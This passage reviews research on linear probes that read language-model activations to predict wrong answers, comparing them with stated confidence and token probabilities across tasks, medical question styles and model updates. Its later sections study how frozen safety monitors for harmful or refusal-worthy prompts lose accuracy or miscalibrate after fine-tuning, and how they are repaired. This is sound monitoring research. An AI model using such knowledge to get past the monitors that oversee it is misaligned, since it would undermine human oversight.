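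A model can express confidence through its wording as well as through a stated number. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models, including then-current closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, on MMLU-Pro. They compared token probabilities, a stated number, and hedging in the reply, such as "probably" or "might", which a separate language model converted into a score. The hedging score did best, beating the next-best method by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC.

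If that holds, studies that compare a probe with a stated number underestimate how well the model's words predict errors. But the judge's scores may reflect more than hedging. Tao and colleagues noticed that small models often didn't follow the instructions, that the judge tended to mark such replies as uncertain, and that many of them were wrong. They checked the judge only on a small scale. They also didn't test probes, reasoning that most users can't access a model's activations, so the study doesn't show whether hedges predict errors better than a probe does. Across the 80 models, how well the hedging score was calibrated was nearly unrelated to how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones.

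*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of stated and internal confidence. It tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, comparing the confidence each model stated with the probability it gave to its chosen option. Within a given model and task, the correlation averaged only 0.135. Adding approval or criticism to the prompt could raise the stated number without bringing it closer to the internal one. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, which carries some of the internal signal but loses much of it.

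Other studies also find only a weak link between stated and internal confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 in four models, and among the small Qwen models the correlation between raw stated confidence and the probe's score was 0.09. A low correlation means the two numbers would often disagree on a user's screen, though it can arise because both scores are near their maximum and vary little. It doesn't show which number to believe, but the four-model study also found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than rescaled token probabilities did.

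The two large studies have conflicting results on post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence was less well calibrated in instruction-tuned models than in base models, with an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. Tao and colleagues found that post-training Qwen3 improved both calibration and ranking for all three of their methods. The studies used different tasks and prompts, which may be enough to explain the conflict, given Kim and Kang's results.

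### Smaller gains on mathematics

The probe's advantage also depends on the subject. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compared stated confidence with the best-performing probe in five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions. The table shows how much the probe improved on stated confidence. A fall in ECE or a rise in AUROC is an improvement.

| Subject | ECE, before answering | AUROC, before answering | ECE, after answering | AUROC, after answering |
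|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Logic | −0.20 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |

Before the model solved a maths problem, the probe was barely better calibrated than the model's own guess. Its lead grew a little afterwards but stayed modest. Similarly, probes on the small Qwen models predicted disagreement among the models' answers better for factual questions, with an average best AUROC of 0.88, than for maths, with 0.79.

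The probe in *Future Confidence Distillation* may have helped less with calculation partly because it read only one token, and the clearest sign of an error in a long calculation may appear earlier in the text. Sarfati and colleagues pooled activations over the text and got a clearer lead on competition mathematics. A medical chatbot mainly needs recall to say whether two drugs can be taken together, and the probe helped more with recall. Working out a child's dose from her weight is arithmetic, so the company would have to test that separately.

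### Is it self-knowledge?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model can predict its own mistakes better than another model can. They trained two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, each to predict which multiple-choice exam questions it and the other would get right.

When the models could read Llama's reply, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did. Qwen answered 83.5% of the questions correctly, against Llama's 78.3%, so it could often recognize Llama's mistakes. To remove that advantage, the researchers hid the reply and showed only the question. The two models then did about equally well, with Llama predicting 77.6% of its own results correctly and Qwen 78.2%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because always predicting "right" would have scored about 78% too, and two models that have learned little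 will also tie.

In a more persuasive experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a single 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on past answers from eight models, each marked right or wrong. With the same amount of training, it predicted errors better than eight separate predictors that each specialized in one model, by 0.041 AUROC on average. On Llama3-70B's answers, its AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own confidence. It also had a lower ECE than Qwen3-32B's own token-based confidence (0.029 against 0.073), although it had not been trained on that model's answers. The question, the chosen option and the wording of the reply all improved its predictions, so a reader who has seen enough examples can learn something about a model's errors from its phrasing.

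This shows that an outside predictor can do very well from text alone. The main comparisons are with confidence scores and other trained language models, not with a probe reading the answering model's activations, so a probe might still do better.

Two results suggest that a probe picks up more than the surface of the text. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared a probe with a predictor built from the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations in it, the stated confidence and the token probability. On TriviaQA, that predictor reached an AUROC of 0.858, while the probe reached 0.948. The second result qualifies the finding that a simple text baseline largely matches probes on factual questions. That baseline, in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, uses only which words a question contains. It matched or beat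 the probe in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set at the first layer where the probe worked at all, usually near the bottom of the network. At each model's best layer, the probe was ahead in all 11, by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC. Picking the best of 21 layers inflates the probe's score somewhat, but probably not enough to account for the larger gaps.

Neither rival predictor was a capable language model reading the whole reply, so such a model could still detect the extra signal from the text. Obeso and colleagues came closest to testing this when they found that probes detect invented details in other models' text almost as well as in text from the model they were trained on. If a model's internals do hold information about its errors that another model couldn't get from the text, that information seems to be a small part of what a probe detects. The practical case for a linear probe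 may then be that it adds almost nothing to the computation the product already does, whereas the outside predictor has to run a second language model over every reply.

### The missing evidence on leading models

Nearly all the evidence for probes comes from small open models. The two models in the head-to-head test have 14 and 8 billion parameters, and the five in *Measurement Validity* have 7 billion or fewer. *Future Confidence Distillation* tests models with up to 32 billion. None of these studies ran a probe on a leading closed model of 2026, because only the developers of those models can read their activations.

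Outsiders can test how well closed models state their confidence, and the results are mixed. Cacioli reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and adds that a related research programme documented uninformative stated confidence in seven frontier models. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* includes OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since overtaken by newer models. Before answering factual questions, these two predicted their own success no better than the small open models did, with an AUROC of 0.61 for both groups. After solving maths problems, they did much better than the small models, at 0.77 against 0.62. The 0.77 is also higher than the probes' average of 0.67 on the small models' maths answers, although these figures aren't strictly comparable because different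 models make different errors.

The gap between words and internals could therefore be narrower in the strongest models, at least on reasoning. Tao and colleagues also found that confidence expressed in words was better calibrated in larger models and in reasoning modes. But a stronger model's activations may also be easier to read, in which case the gap would remain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could check this in their own models by running an experiment like the head-to-head test, which needed about 10,000 labelled answers to fit its probe.

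## Do probes hold up on unfamiliar questions?

A company could train its probe on 10,000 labelled trivia answers and then use it in a chatbot whose users ask about painkillers. Researchers call this mismatch between training questions and users' questions "distribution shift". Some studies report that probes still work under distribution shift and others report that they fail, partly because the studies changed different things about the questions. Updating the model can also make a probe less reliable, but the model stays the same in the experiments below.

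### When the direction changes

A linear probe reads only one direction in the space of activations. If right and wrong answers to new questions differ along some other direction, the probe will miss the difference even though the activations still contain it.

Imagine a model with only two activations, x and y. On trivia, its right answers lie at the point (3, 1) and its wrong ones at (1, 1), so the line x = 2 separates them. A probe trained on these answers might learn

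p = sigmoid(2x − 4)

It ignores y, which is the same for both groups. The table shows its scores on trivia and on two other kinds of question.

| Questions | Right answers at | Wrong answers at | Score for right answers | Score for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 88% | 12% |
| Trivia in slang | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | 98% | 50% |
| Drug interactions | (3, 3) | (3, 1) | 88% | 88% |

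Slang moves both the right and the wrong answers one step along x. The probe still ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is still 1, but its confidence percentages are no longer accurate. Rescaling the percentages using some labelled slang questions would correct them.

On drug interactions, right and wrong answers differ only in y. The probe gives 88% to all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5 and rescaling can't separate them. A new probe using the line y = 2 would separate them perfectly. Its direction is at right angles to the old probe's, so their cosine similarity is 0.

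### From one task to another

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in real models in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained a linear probe on each of seven sets of questions and tested it on the other six. The probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts, worked fairly well on one another's questions. The probes for biology and for two sets of maths problems mostly failed outside their own subjects, and probes trained on other subjects failed on the biology and maths questions. A probe trained on trivia may therefore be unreliable in a medical chatbot.

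The directions of the probes partly explain this. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. More similar probes transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer. "Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these pairs, since a similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees.

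Training on more tasks didn't solve the problem. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of the seven tasks, it did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A probe made of 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them did no better. But a single probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well as the probes trained on individual tasks. One probe can apparently cover many subjects if its training includes each of them.

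### Longer answers and the choice of marker

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes on questions that were less and less like the test questions. Three of their test sets had short answers, averaging two words, and three had longer ones, averaging 38. The longer answers were replies to biomedical questions and summaries of news stories, and they were still much shorter than a typical chatbot reply.

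Because an answer can be partly right, the researchers used the prediction-rejection ratio instead of AUROC. It removes the least confident answers step by step and tracks the average quality of the rest. The score is 1 if confidence ranks the answers perfectly by quality and 0 if the ranking is random.

They also marked the answers with AlignScore, a small language model trained to check whether a text agrees with a reference, and compared its marks with those from OpenAI's GPT-5. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with a small non-linear probe that reads a middle layer, the design that held up best overall. Every probe had 1,800 training examples.

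| Training data | Short answers, AlignScore | Short answers, GPT-5 | Longer answers, AlignScore | Longer answers, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

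On unfamiliar questions, the probe's score dropped by between a fifth and three-fifths for short answers. For longer answers, it dropped nearly to chance when measured with AlignScore, and somewhat less when measured with GPT-5.

The marks used in training made an even bigger difference. For the biomedical questions, Stacey and colleagues also trained probes on GPT-5's marks. A probe trained this way on a different task scored 0.46 when GPT-5 marked the test and 0.13 when AlignScore did. Even one trained on the biomedical dataset itself scored 0.69 with GPT-5's marks and −0.08, slightly worse than chance, with AlignScore's. Whether probes work on longer answers therefore depends on which marks one trusts. GPT-5's marks matched one researcher's preferences among news summaries somewhat better than AlignScore's did, but the check covered only 50 pairs and the difference could be chance.

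Some design choices that hardly mattered on familiar questions had a large effect on new ones. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole answer scored 0.58 on familiar questions, and one that read only the last token scored 0.57. After training on a different task, they scored 0.25 and 0.09. Reading the last layer instead of a middle one caused a similar drop. A company that tests only on familiar questions could easily pick the worse design. Azizian and colleagues' main results come from a single token at the last layer, so they may understate how well probes can transfer. However, probes three-quarters of the way through the model gave similar results.

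### From one medical exam to another

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) ran the closest test to the painkiller chatbot case in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They changed the style of medical questions, the specialty and the exam separately to see which change made the probes perform worse.

One test used 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its right answer and one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and casual internet writing. In the casual style, one question became "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol". Four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters were asked whether each answer was correct, while a linear probe trained on 400 of the textbook-style questions read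 their activations. The wrong answers were exam options, so they may differ from the errors a chatbot makes by itself.

| What changed | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Specialty: eight that were not in the training data | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Style: patient | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Style: casual | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Style: clinical note | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Exam: medical part of MMLU | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Exam: MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams | 0.78 | 0.56 |

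A new specialty barely lowered the probe's score, and a new style lowered it by 0.095 on average. Switching to MedMCQA lowered it by 0.21, to only a little better than chance, although the subject was still medicine. A probe trained on MedMCQA also did poorly on MedQA, scoring only 0.61.

The average understates the effect of style. Clinical notes reduced performance more than the switch to MMLU did. The researchers also chose the best layer for each style after seeing the results, which a company can't do for questions it hasn't seen yet. When they chose the layer using only textbook questions, the average loss from a change of style rose to 0.160. Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered some of the loss, about 0.06 on average, but slightly reduced performance on textbook questions.

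Mishra and colleagues tried to find out what was different about MedMCQA. Its questions are short, while MedQA's describe a patient at length, so they had Claude expand 100 MedMCQA questions into patient descriptions without changing the answers. The AUROC barely changed (0.559 against 0.561). They also argue that differences in style and topic are too small to explain the drop. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong options are written.

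The probe may also have partly learned to detect long answers. Claude tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA questions. On the original MedMCQA, the same classifier scored 0.52. When Claude rewrote the MedMCQA answers as well as the questions, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.73, which would be consistent with the probe relying partly on length.

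But length can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also tested the probe on 84 questions that people had posted on Reddit, whose right and wrong answers were almost equal in length. It scored 0.70 and 0.68 on the two larger models, close to its results on Claude's imitation of patients. On the two smaller models it scored 0.61 and 0.54.

The probe's percentages were less reliable across question styles than its ranking of answers. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 in textbook style, 0.97 in patient style and 0.04 in casual style. A company that displayed these scores could show a patient 90% confidence beside an answer that was probably wrong. Platt scaling reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135, which is still high. It also needs labelled questions in each style.

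Some of the probe's most confident errors would matter for drug advice. It gave a score near zero to the correct statement that a drug was *not* likely to be the cause of a patient's symptoms, apparently because of the negation. A correct warning such as "No, you should not take these together" is also negated, so the probe might score it too low as well. The researchers found this pattern by reading a few dozen errors from one model, so they can't say how common it is.

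### Where probes kept their lead

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a probe that did work on new questions. The prompt lists eight noun-action pairs, adds some meaningless filler, and asks which action goes with one of the nouns. The probe predicts the right action from the model's activations. If its prediction matches the model's answer, the confidence score is the probe's confidence. Otherwise, the score is the negative of that number.

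The researchers fitted the probe once and then changed the test. They compared the probe with the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between the raw scores of its top two options. On the original task, the probe's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.120. This lead was 0.110 with new nouns and actions, 0.104 with a new kind of filler and 0.086 with a different amount of filler, for an average of 0.100. The probe did better for all six models under each of these changes. When two things changed at once, the average lead fell to about 0.07, and one model's probe did worse than the model's own confidence.

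These are mild changes to an artificial task whose answer is a single word from the prompt. The success also depends on comparing the probe's answer with the model's. On its own, the probe's confidence was no better than the model's even on familiar questions, with a difference of 0.003 across 16 models. The result therefore supports flagging disagreements between the probe and the model, but not displaying the probe's percentage.

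Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) studied a more practical task in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered yes or no to whether each program was correct. A linear probe estimated whether that answer was right. The researchers trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another, or trained it on programming puzzles and tested it on everyday tasks that use software libraries. They compared the probe with the probability the model gave to its yes or no, which needs no probe.

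| Model and test | Probe trained on the same kind | Probe trained on another kind | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, three programming languages | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss, three programming languages | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-Coder, library tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Coder, puzzles | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss, library tasks | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss, puzzles | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

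In a new language, the probe's score dropped by about 0.10 but still beat the token probability's, though only narrowly for Qwen3-Coder. On a new kind of task, the probe did no better than chance.

Campos and colleagues improved transfer between languages for Qwen3-Coder by restricting the probe to six directions in the activations that control the model's verdict. Copying that part of the activations from one program's run into another's also carried over the yes-or-no verdict, which showed that they had found the right directions. The restricted probe fell only from 0.76 to 0.73, while probes restricted to random sets of six directions did much worse. The method didn't clearly help with gpt-oss, and it didn't transfer reliably between puzzles and library tasks.

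The studies agree more once you account for how much the questions differ from the probe's training data. Probes usually stay useful when the task is the same and only the vocabulary, programming language or medical specialty is new. They often fail when the task or the source of the questions changes. They also seem to do worse on longer answers, but the evidence is less clear because the test sets with longer answers also involved different tasks and were harder to grade. Broad training data helps on short answers, though less than including the target subject. If a chatbot answered patients in paragraphs but its probe was trained on trivia, the task, question source and answer length would all be new to the probe, and its training data would be narrow and include no patient questions.

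### Does stated confidence hold up better?

A probe can get much worse on new questions and still be the best signal available, as it was in the programming-language test. A company therefore has to compare the probe with the model's stated confidence on new questions, not just measure how much worse the probe gets.

Token probabilities are hard for probes to beat on short answers because they need no training on labelled questions. In Stacey and colleagues' tests on Llama, the probability of the whole answer scored 0.57 on short answers, ahead of every probe on unfamiliar questions except one hybrid that also used that probability. On longer answers it scored −0.01, so even a poor probe did slightly better. In the medical study, the model was asked whether an answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was used as a measure of confidence. A change of style lowered this measure's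 score by 0.063 and the probe's by 0.095. On the two larger models, the measure was about as accurate as the probe overall.

None of these five studies tested the confidence a model *states*, which the probe would replace on the screen. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* has the best evidence on how stated confidence holds up. Moving from TriviaQA to Natural Questions lowered AUROC by about 0.12 for both the probe and the stated number, so the probe kept its lead. Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster also stated much less informative probabilities on the Al Jazeera questions than on its usual ones. But both experiments used short answers and fairly similar tasks, where probes do best. None of these studies shows whether a probe trained on trivia would beat a medical chatbot's stated confidence on long answers about drugs.

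### Can a product tell when its probe is out of range?

You can't tell from a probe's score whether a question is unfamiliar. A product could measure how far the activations are from those in the training data and rely on the probe less as the distance grows. Stacey and colleagues built such a system. It weights the probe and the token probability equally for the most familiar questions, then gradually shifts weight to the token probability as questions become less familiar. Once a question is further out than half of the training examples, the system ignores the probe.

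The combined system worked well on short answers. For Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar questions and between 0.57 and 0.61 on unfamiliar ones, while the probe alone fell as low as 0.26. On longer answers, the system scored about zero on unfamiliar questions because the token probability it fell back on was useless there. Recognizing an unfamiliar question helps only if the product has a better way to handle it, such as running a search or asking a pharmacist.

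A question's distance from the training questions is also an imperfect warning that a probe will fail. Mishra and colleagues report that the Reddit questions looked less like the training questions than MedMCQA did on every surface measure, yet for the larger models the probe worked better on the Reddit questions. A warning based on how unusual the text looks would have flagged the wrong questions. A measure based on activations might do better. Azizian and colleagues found that activations form separate clusters for different tasks, but they didn't test whether the distance between clusters predicts a probe's errors.

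A company could instead make the probe more cautious everywhere. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and used them to approve answers on a seventh, aiming to approve no more than 30% of the wrong ones. With an ordinary threshold, the probes approved an average of 34% of wrong answers and 52% of right ones. A stricter method designed for new tasks cut wrong approvals to 9%, but it approved only 24% of right answers. A product using this method would send about three in four correct answers for a search or a human check.

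The most direct test is to have pharmacists mark a few hundred of the chatbot's real answers, then compare how well the probe and the stated confidence predict those marks. The sample has to include questions written the way patients write them, because a threshold that works for textbook English may be useless for someone typing in slang.

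## Do probes hold up when the model is updated?

Pharmacists' marks would show how well a probe works on one version of the chatbot, but companies often change their models. They compress a model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it on new data, or switch to the developer's next release. A frozen probe is one that the company keeps unchanged through such an update, so its weights were fitted to a model the product no longer uses.

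### What an update does to a score

The developer fitted the probe's w and b to the old model's activations. After fine-tuning, the same question produces different activations. If the update moves the activations h by d, the sum that goes into the sigmoid becomes

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

If a model update shifts an activation by d, the score of a fixed linear probe with weights w changes by w·d before the sigmoid. A small shift along w can therefore change the score more than a large shift perpendicular to it.

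Suppose an update adds 1 to every score before the sigmoid. The table shows the result for four answers, including the one about the painkiller.

| Answer | Old score before the sigmoid | Shown before the update | Shown after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 88% | 95% |
| Second | 1.0 | 73% | 88% |
| Painkiller | 0.2 | 55% | 77% |
| Fourth | −1.0 | 27% | 50% |

The answers stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. But if the new model is only as accurate as the old one, every percentage is too high. The woman would see 77% beside an answer that still has a 55% chance of being right, and a rule that sends medical answers below 70% to a pharmacist would let it through. An update can more easily make a displayed percentage wrong than a ranking, and a developer who checked only AUROC afterward would miss the problem. Real updates can also move right and wrong answers by different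 amounts, which makes the ranking worse too.

### Compression and light fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often a frozen probe ranks prompts less accurately after the model is updated. The probes were four safety monitors, which flag harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained them on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and then ran them unchanged on up to twelve updated versions of each. With six layers and five training runs per monitor, this made 2,520 comparisons. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop.

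| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| Light fine-tuning | 1,440 | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| Light fine-tuning of a compressed model | 240 | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

The compression method was quantization, which stores each of the model's weights with fewer bits. The big-drop rate after quantization ranged from 0.8% to 3.3%, depending on the type used. The light fine-tuning was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan's explanation for the difference is that compression methods aim to preserve the model's outputs, which also keeps its activations nearly the same, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

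Big drops occurred in 57% of comparisons for the personal information monitor, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Monitors with lower starting AUROCs had big drops more often. The starting AUROCs ranged from 0.85 for personal information to 0.99 for requests to refuse. Four monitors are too few to establish a rule, and some of the fine-tuning deliberately changed how the models handled personal information. But probes for correctness often start at 0.85 or below, so they may be among the more fragile.

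Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information the probes used, not destroyed it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan then repaired the old probes without any labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the updated one, and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map that converts the new activations into the old ones.
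3. Let the frozen probe read the converted activations.

Of 216 comparisons, 111 needed repair, and this realignment fixed them all. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a probe as fixed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. Still, the personal-information monitor returned almost exactly to its starting AUROC.

### When the ranking holds and the scale moves

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied model updates that developers had released. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with its updated version and kept the same probe and cutoff. The main results come from 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

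The false-alarm rate rose most when they replaced the base version of Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version, from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. AUROC fell by 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons, even though AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 and all 18 would have met Duan's criteria.

In one comparison, the scores fell instead of rising. When Shire and Kim switched from the first instruction-tuned Mistral to the second, false alarms dropped to about a twentieth of the earlier rate, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 74% to 37%. AUROC again hardly changed. If an update shifted a correctness probe's scores in these ways, a chatbot would show too much confidence in its wrong answers after a rise and too little in many of its right answers after a fall.

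Most of the damage came from replacing a base model with an instruction-tuned one, which a company with a working chatbot rarely does. Of the eight updates that started from a post-trained model, only two changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of two or more. This is encouraging, but the two groups of tests also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

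Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes with two numbers, the average of the harmless prompts' scores and their spread. They estimated each new score from the old score x as

new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages before and after the update, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations. This came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in false alarms in 90% of 63 comparisons. A shift in the average alone managed 73%. The formula has the same shape as Platt scaling, az + b, so refitting two constants might undo much of the damage to a displayed confidence. Temperature scaling might not be enough, because dividing every score by one constant can't reverse a shift.

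Realignment was less useful here than in Duan's tests, because the updates had barely affected the ranking and realignment often failed to correct the scale. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the map. One left the false-alarm rate wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and the other in 13 of them. A simpler repair worked better. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and moved the cutoff so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where they tried it, this brought the average false-alarm rate to within 4% of its target.

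False alarms can increase after an update even when the activations look similar. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, false alarms roughly tripled, although a standard similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, stayed above 0.99 at every layer.

### Probes on distilled models

Distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger one, changes the model much more than LoRA does. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to detect harmful requests. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from those base models, and to chat versions made by the base models' developers.

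In the new models, the direction that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test and −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources, so rotation alone is a poor reason to discard a probe. Geometry helps explain the small change. If the line between two groups turns by 30 degrees and the distance between them stays the same, a probe that reads only the old direction still measures cos 30°, or 87%, of that distance. The probes on distilled models kept 88 to 98%, which is more than this calculation predicts.

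A probe that transfers well may have been inaccurate before the update. On the second set of prompts, these probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

It isn't clear why Duan found so many big drops when the other two studies found almost none, but one likely reason is where the probes read. Duan used the last token of the prompt and counted results from all six layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and chose the best layer. Tsatsos did much the same with the last eight tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation. In that study, probes for a text's authorship worked across base and post-trained models with little loss when they read the text itself. But at the position where the model forms its answer, post-training had rearranged the information and, in some models, weakened it.

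### Do probes for correctness behave the same way?

All three studies of frozen probes concern safety monitors. A correctness probe calculates its scores with the same arithmetic, so a model update can shift them in the same way, but there are two reasons to expect updates to cause more problems for correctness probes.

Correctness probes often read the model's answer instead of the user's prompt. In 12 comparisons, Duan tested safety monitors that read the answer, and their AUROC fell by 0.08 after the model was updated, compared with 0.03 for probes that read the prompt.

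The other is that correctness labels may no longer apply after an update. Shire and Kim could reuse their 1,000 stored prompts because a harmless prompt is still harmless when the model changes. But whether an answer is right depends on what the model writes. If the old chatbot wrongly said yes about the painkiller and the new one says no, the old label of "wrong" no longer applies, and a pharmacist may have to label the new answer.

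The closest evidence on correctness comes from a conference submission, described by Shire and Kim, on models that read both images and text. Its probes predicted the models' errors. Post-training mostly shifted the scores up or down together, which preserved their ranking but not their calibration. The submission also proves that no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update. If the average score rises from 55% to 70%, the model may have become more accurate or the probe's scale may have moved, and only labelled answers can distinguish the two. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports a similar effect when the language changes, with the ranking carrying over more reliably than the percentages.

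Retraining a probe after an update may not restore its earlier performance. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) trained separate probes to detect hallucinations before and after light fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' probes were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the original ones, while uncertainty scores computed from the models' outputs improved in almost every setting. After such an update, a company shouldn't assume that the probe has kept its lead over signals that don't need access to the activations.

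In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) designed a probe that depends less on any one model. They picked 300 reference questions, called anchors. For each new question, the probe reads the angles between that question's activations and those of the anchors. After an update, the developer runs the anchors through the new model and measures the angles again, which requires no labels. If the update rotated all the activations together, the angles and the probe's score stay the same.

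Their tests included a probe that predicts, after 128 tokens of reasoning, whether a model will solve a maths problem. When trained and tested on the same model, an angle-based version had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary probe. Across tasks, the angle-based probes kept on average at least 85% of their advantage over chance when moved to an entirely different model. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would typically score about 0.75 or better after the move. Some results were worse, such as a fall from 0.89 to about 0.73 on questions that invite common misconceptions. The angle-based probes also held up better than ordinary ones after updates, but that test used safety prompts. AUROC measures only ranking, so a company would still have to check any percentage it wanted to display.

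### What happens when the model learns something

An update can also change what the model knows. A good confidence score should then rise on questions the model has learned to answer and fall on those it has forgotten. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* tests this with versions of three open models saved at different points in their initial training.

Successive versions of a model mostly get the same questions right, so a score that measured only how hard each question was would look good on every version, even if it didn't track what the model knew. The researchers therefore built contrast sets, which contain only questions that one version answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. Suppose an early version says the painkiller is safe with the woman's tablets, and a later one correctly says it isn't. A useful score is higher for the later answer,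 but a score based only on the question is the same for both, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The table shows the results for Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The trained estimators are LoRA additions, not linear probes, and they make the model state a confidence from 0 to 9.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 |
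| Estimator trained on earlier versions | 0.834 | 0.759 |
| Estimator trained on the later versions | 0.890 | 0.825 |
| Always trusting the later version more | 0.549 | 0.735 |

On all questions, sampling consistency did as well as the estimator trained on the later versions. On the contrast set, it scored well below that estimator (0.760 against 0.825). Later versions are usually right when two versions disagree, so trusting the later one scored 0.735, and sampling consistency improved little on that. The estimator trained on earlier versions did no better.

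An ordinary test can hide this weakness. On TriviaQA, the researchers took an earlier version's confidence scores and attached them to later versions' answers to the same questions. These scores contained no information about the update, yet their AUROC on the full set was about 0.83 or higher for all three models. On the contrast sets it was exactly 0.5, which is chance level. A company that reran its usual test after an update could therefore see a respectable AUROC from scores that didn't reflect anything the model had learned in the update.

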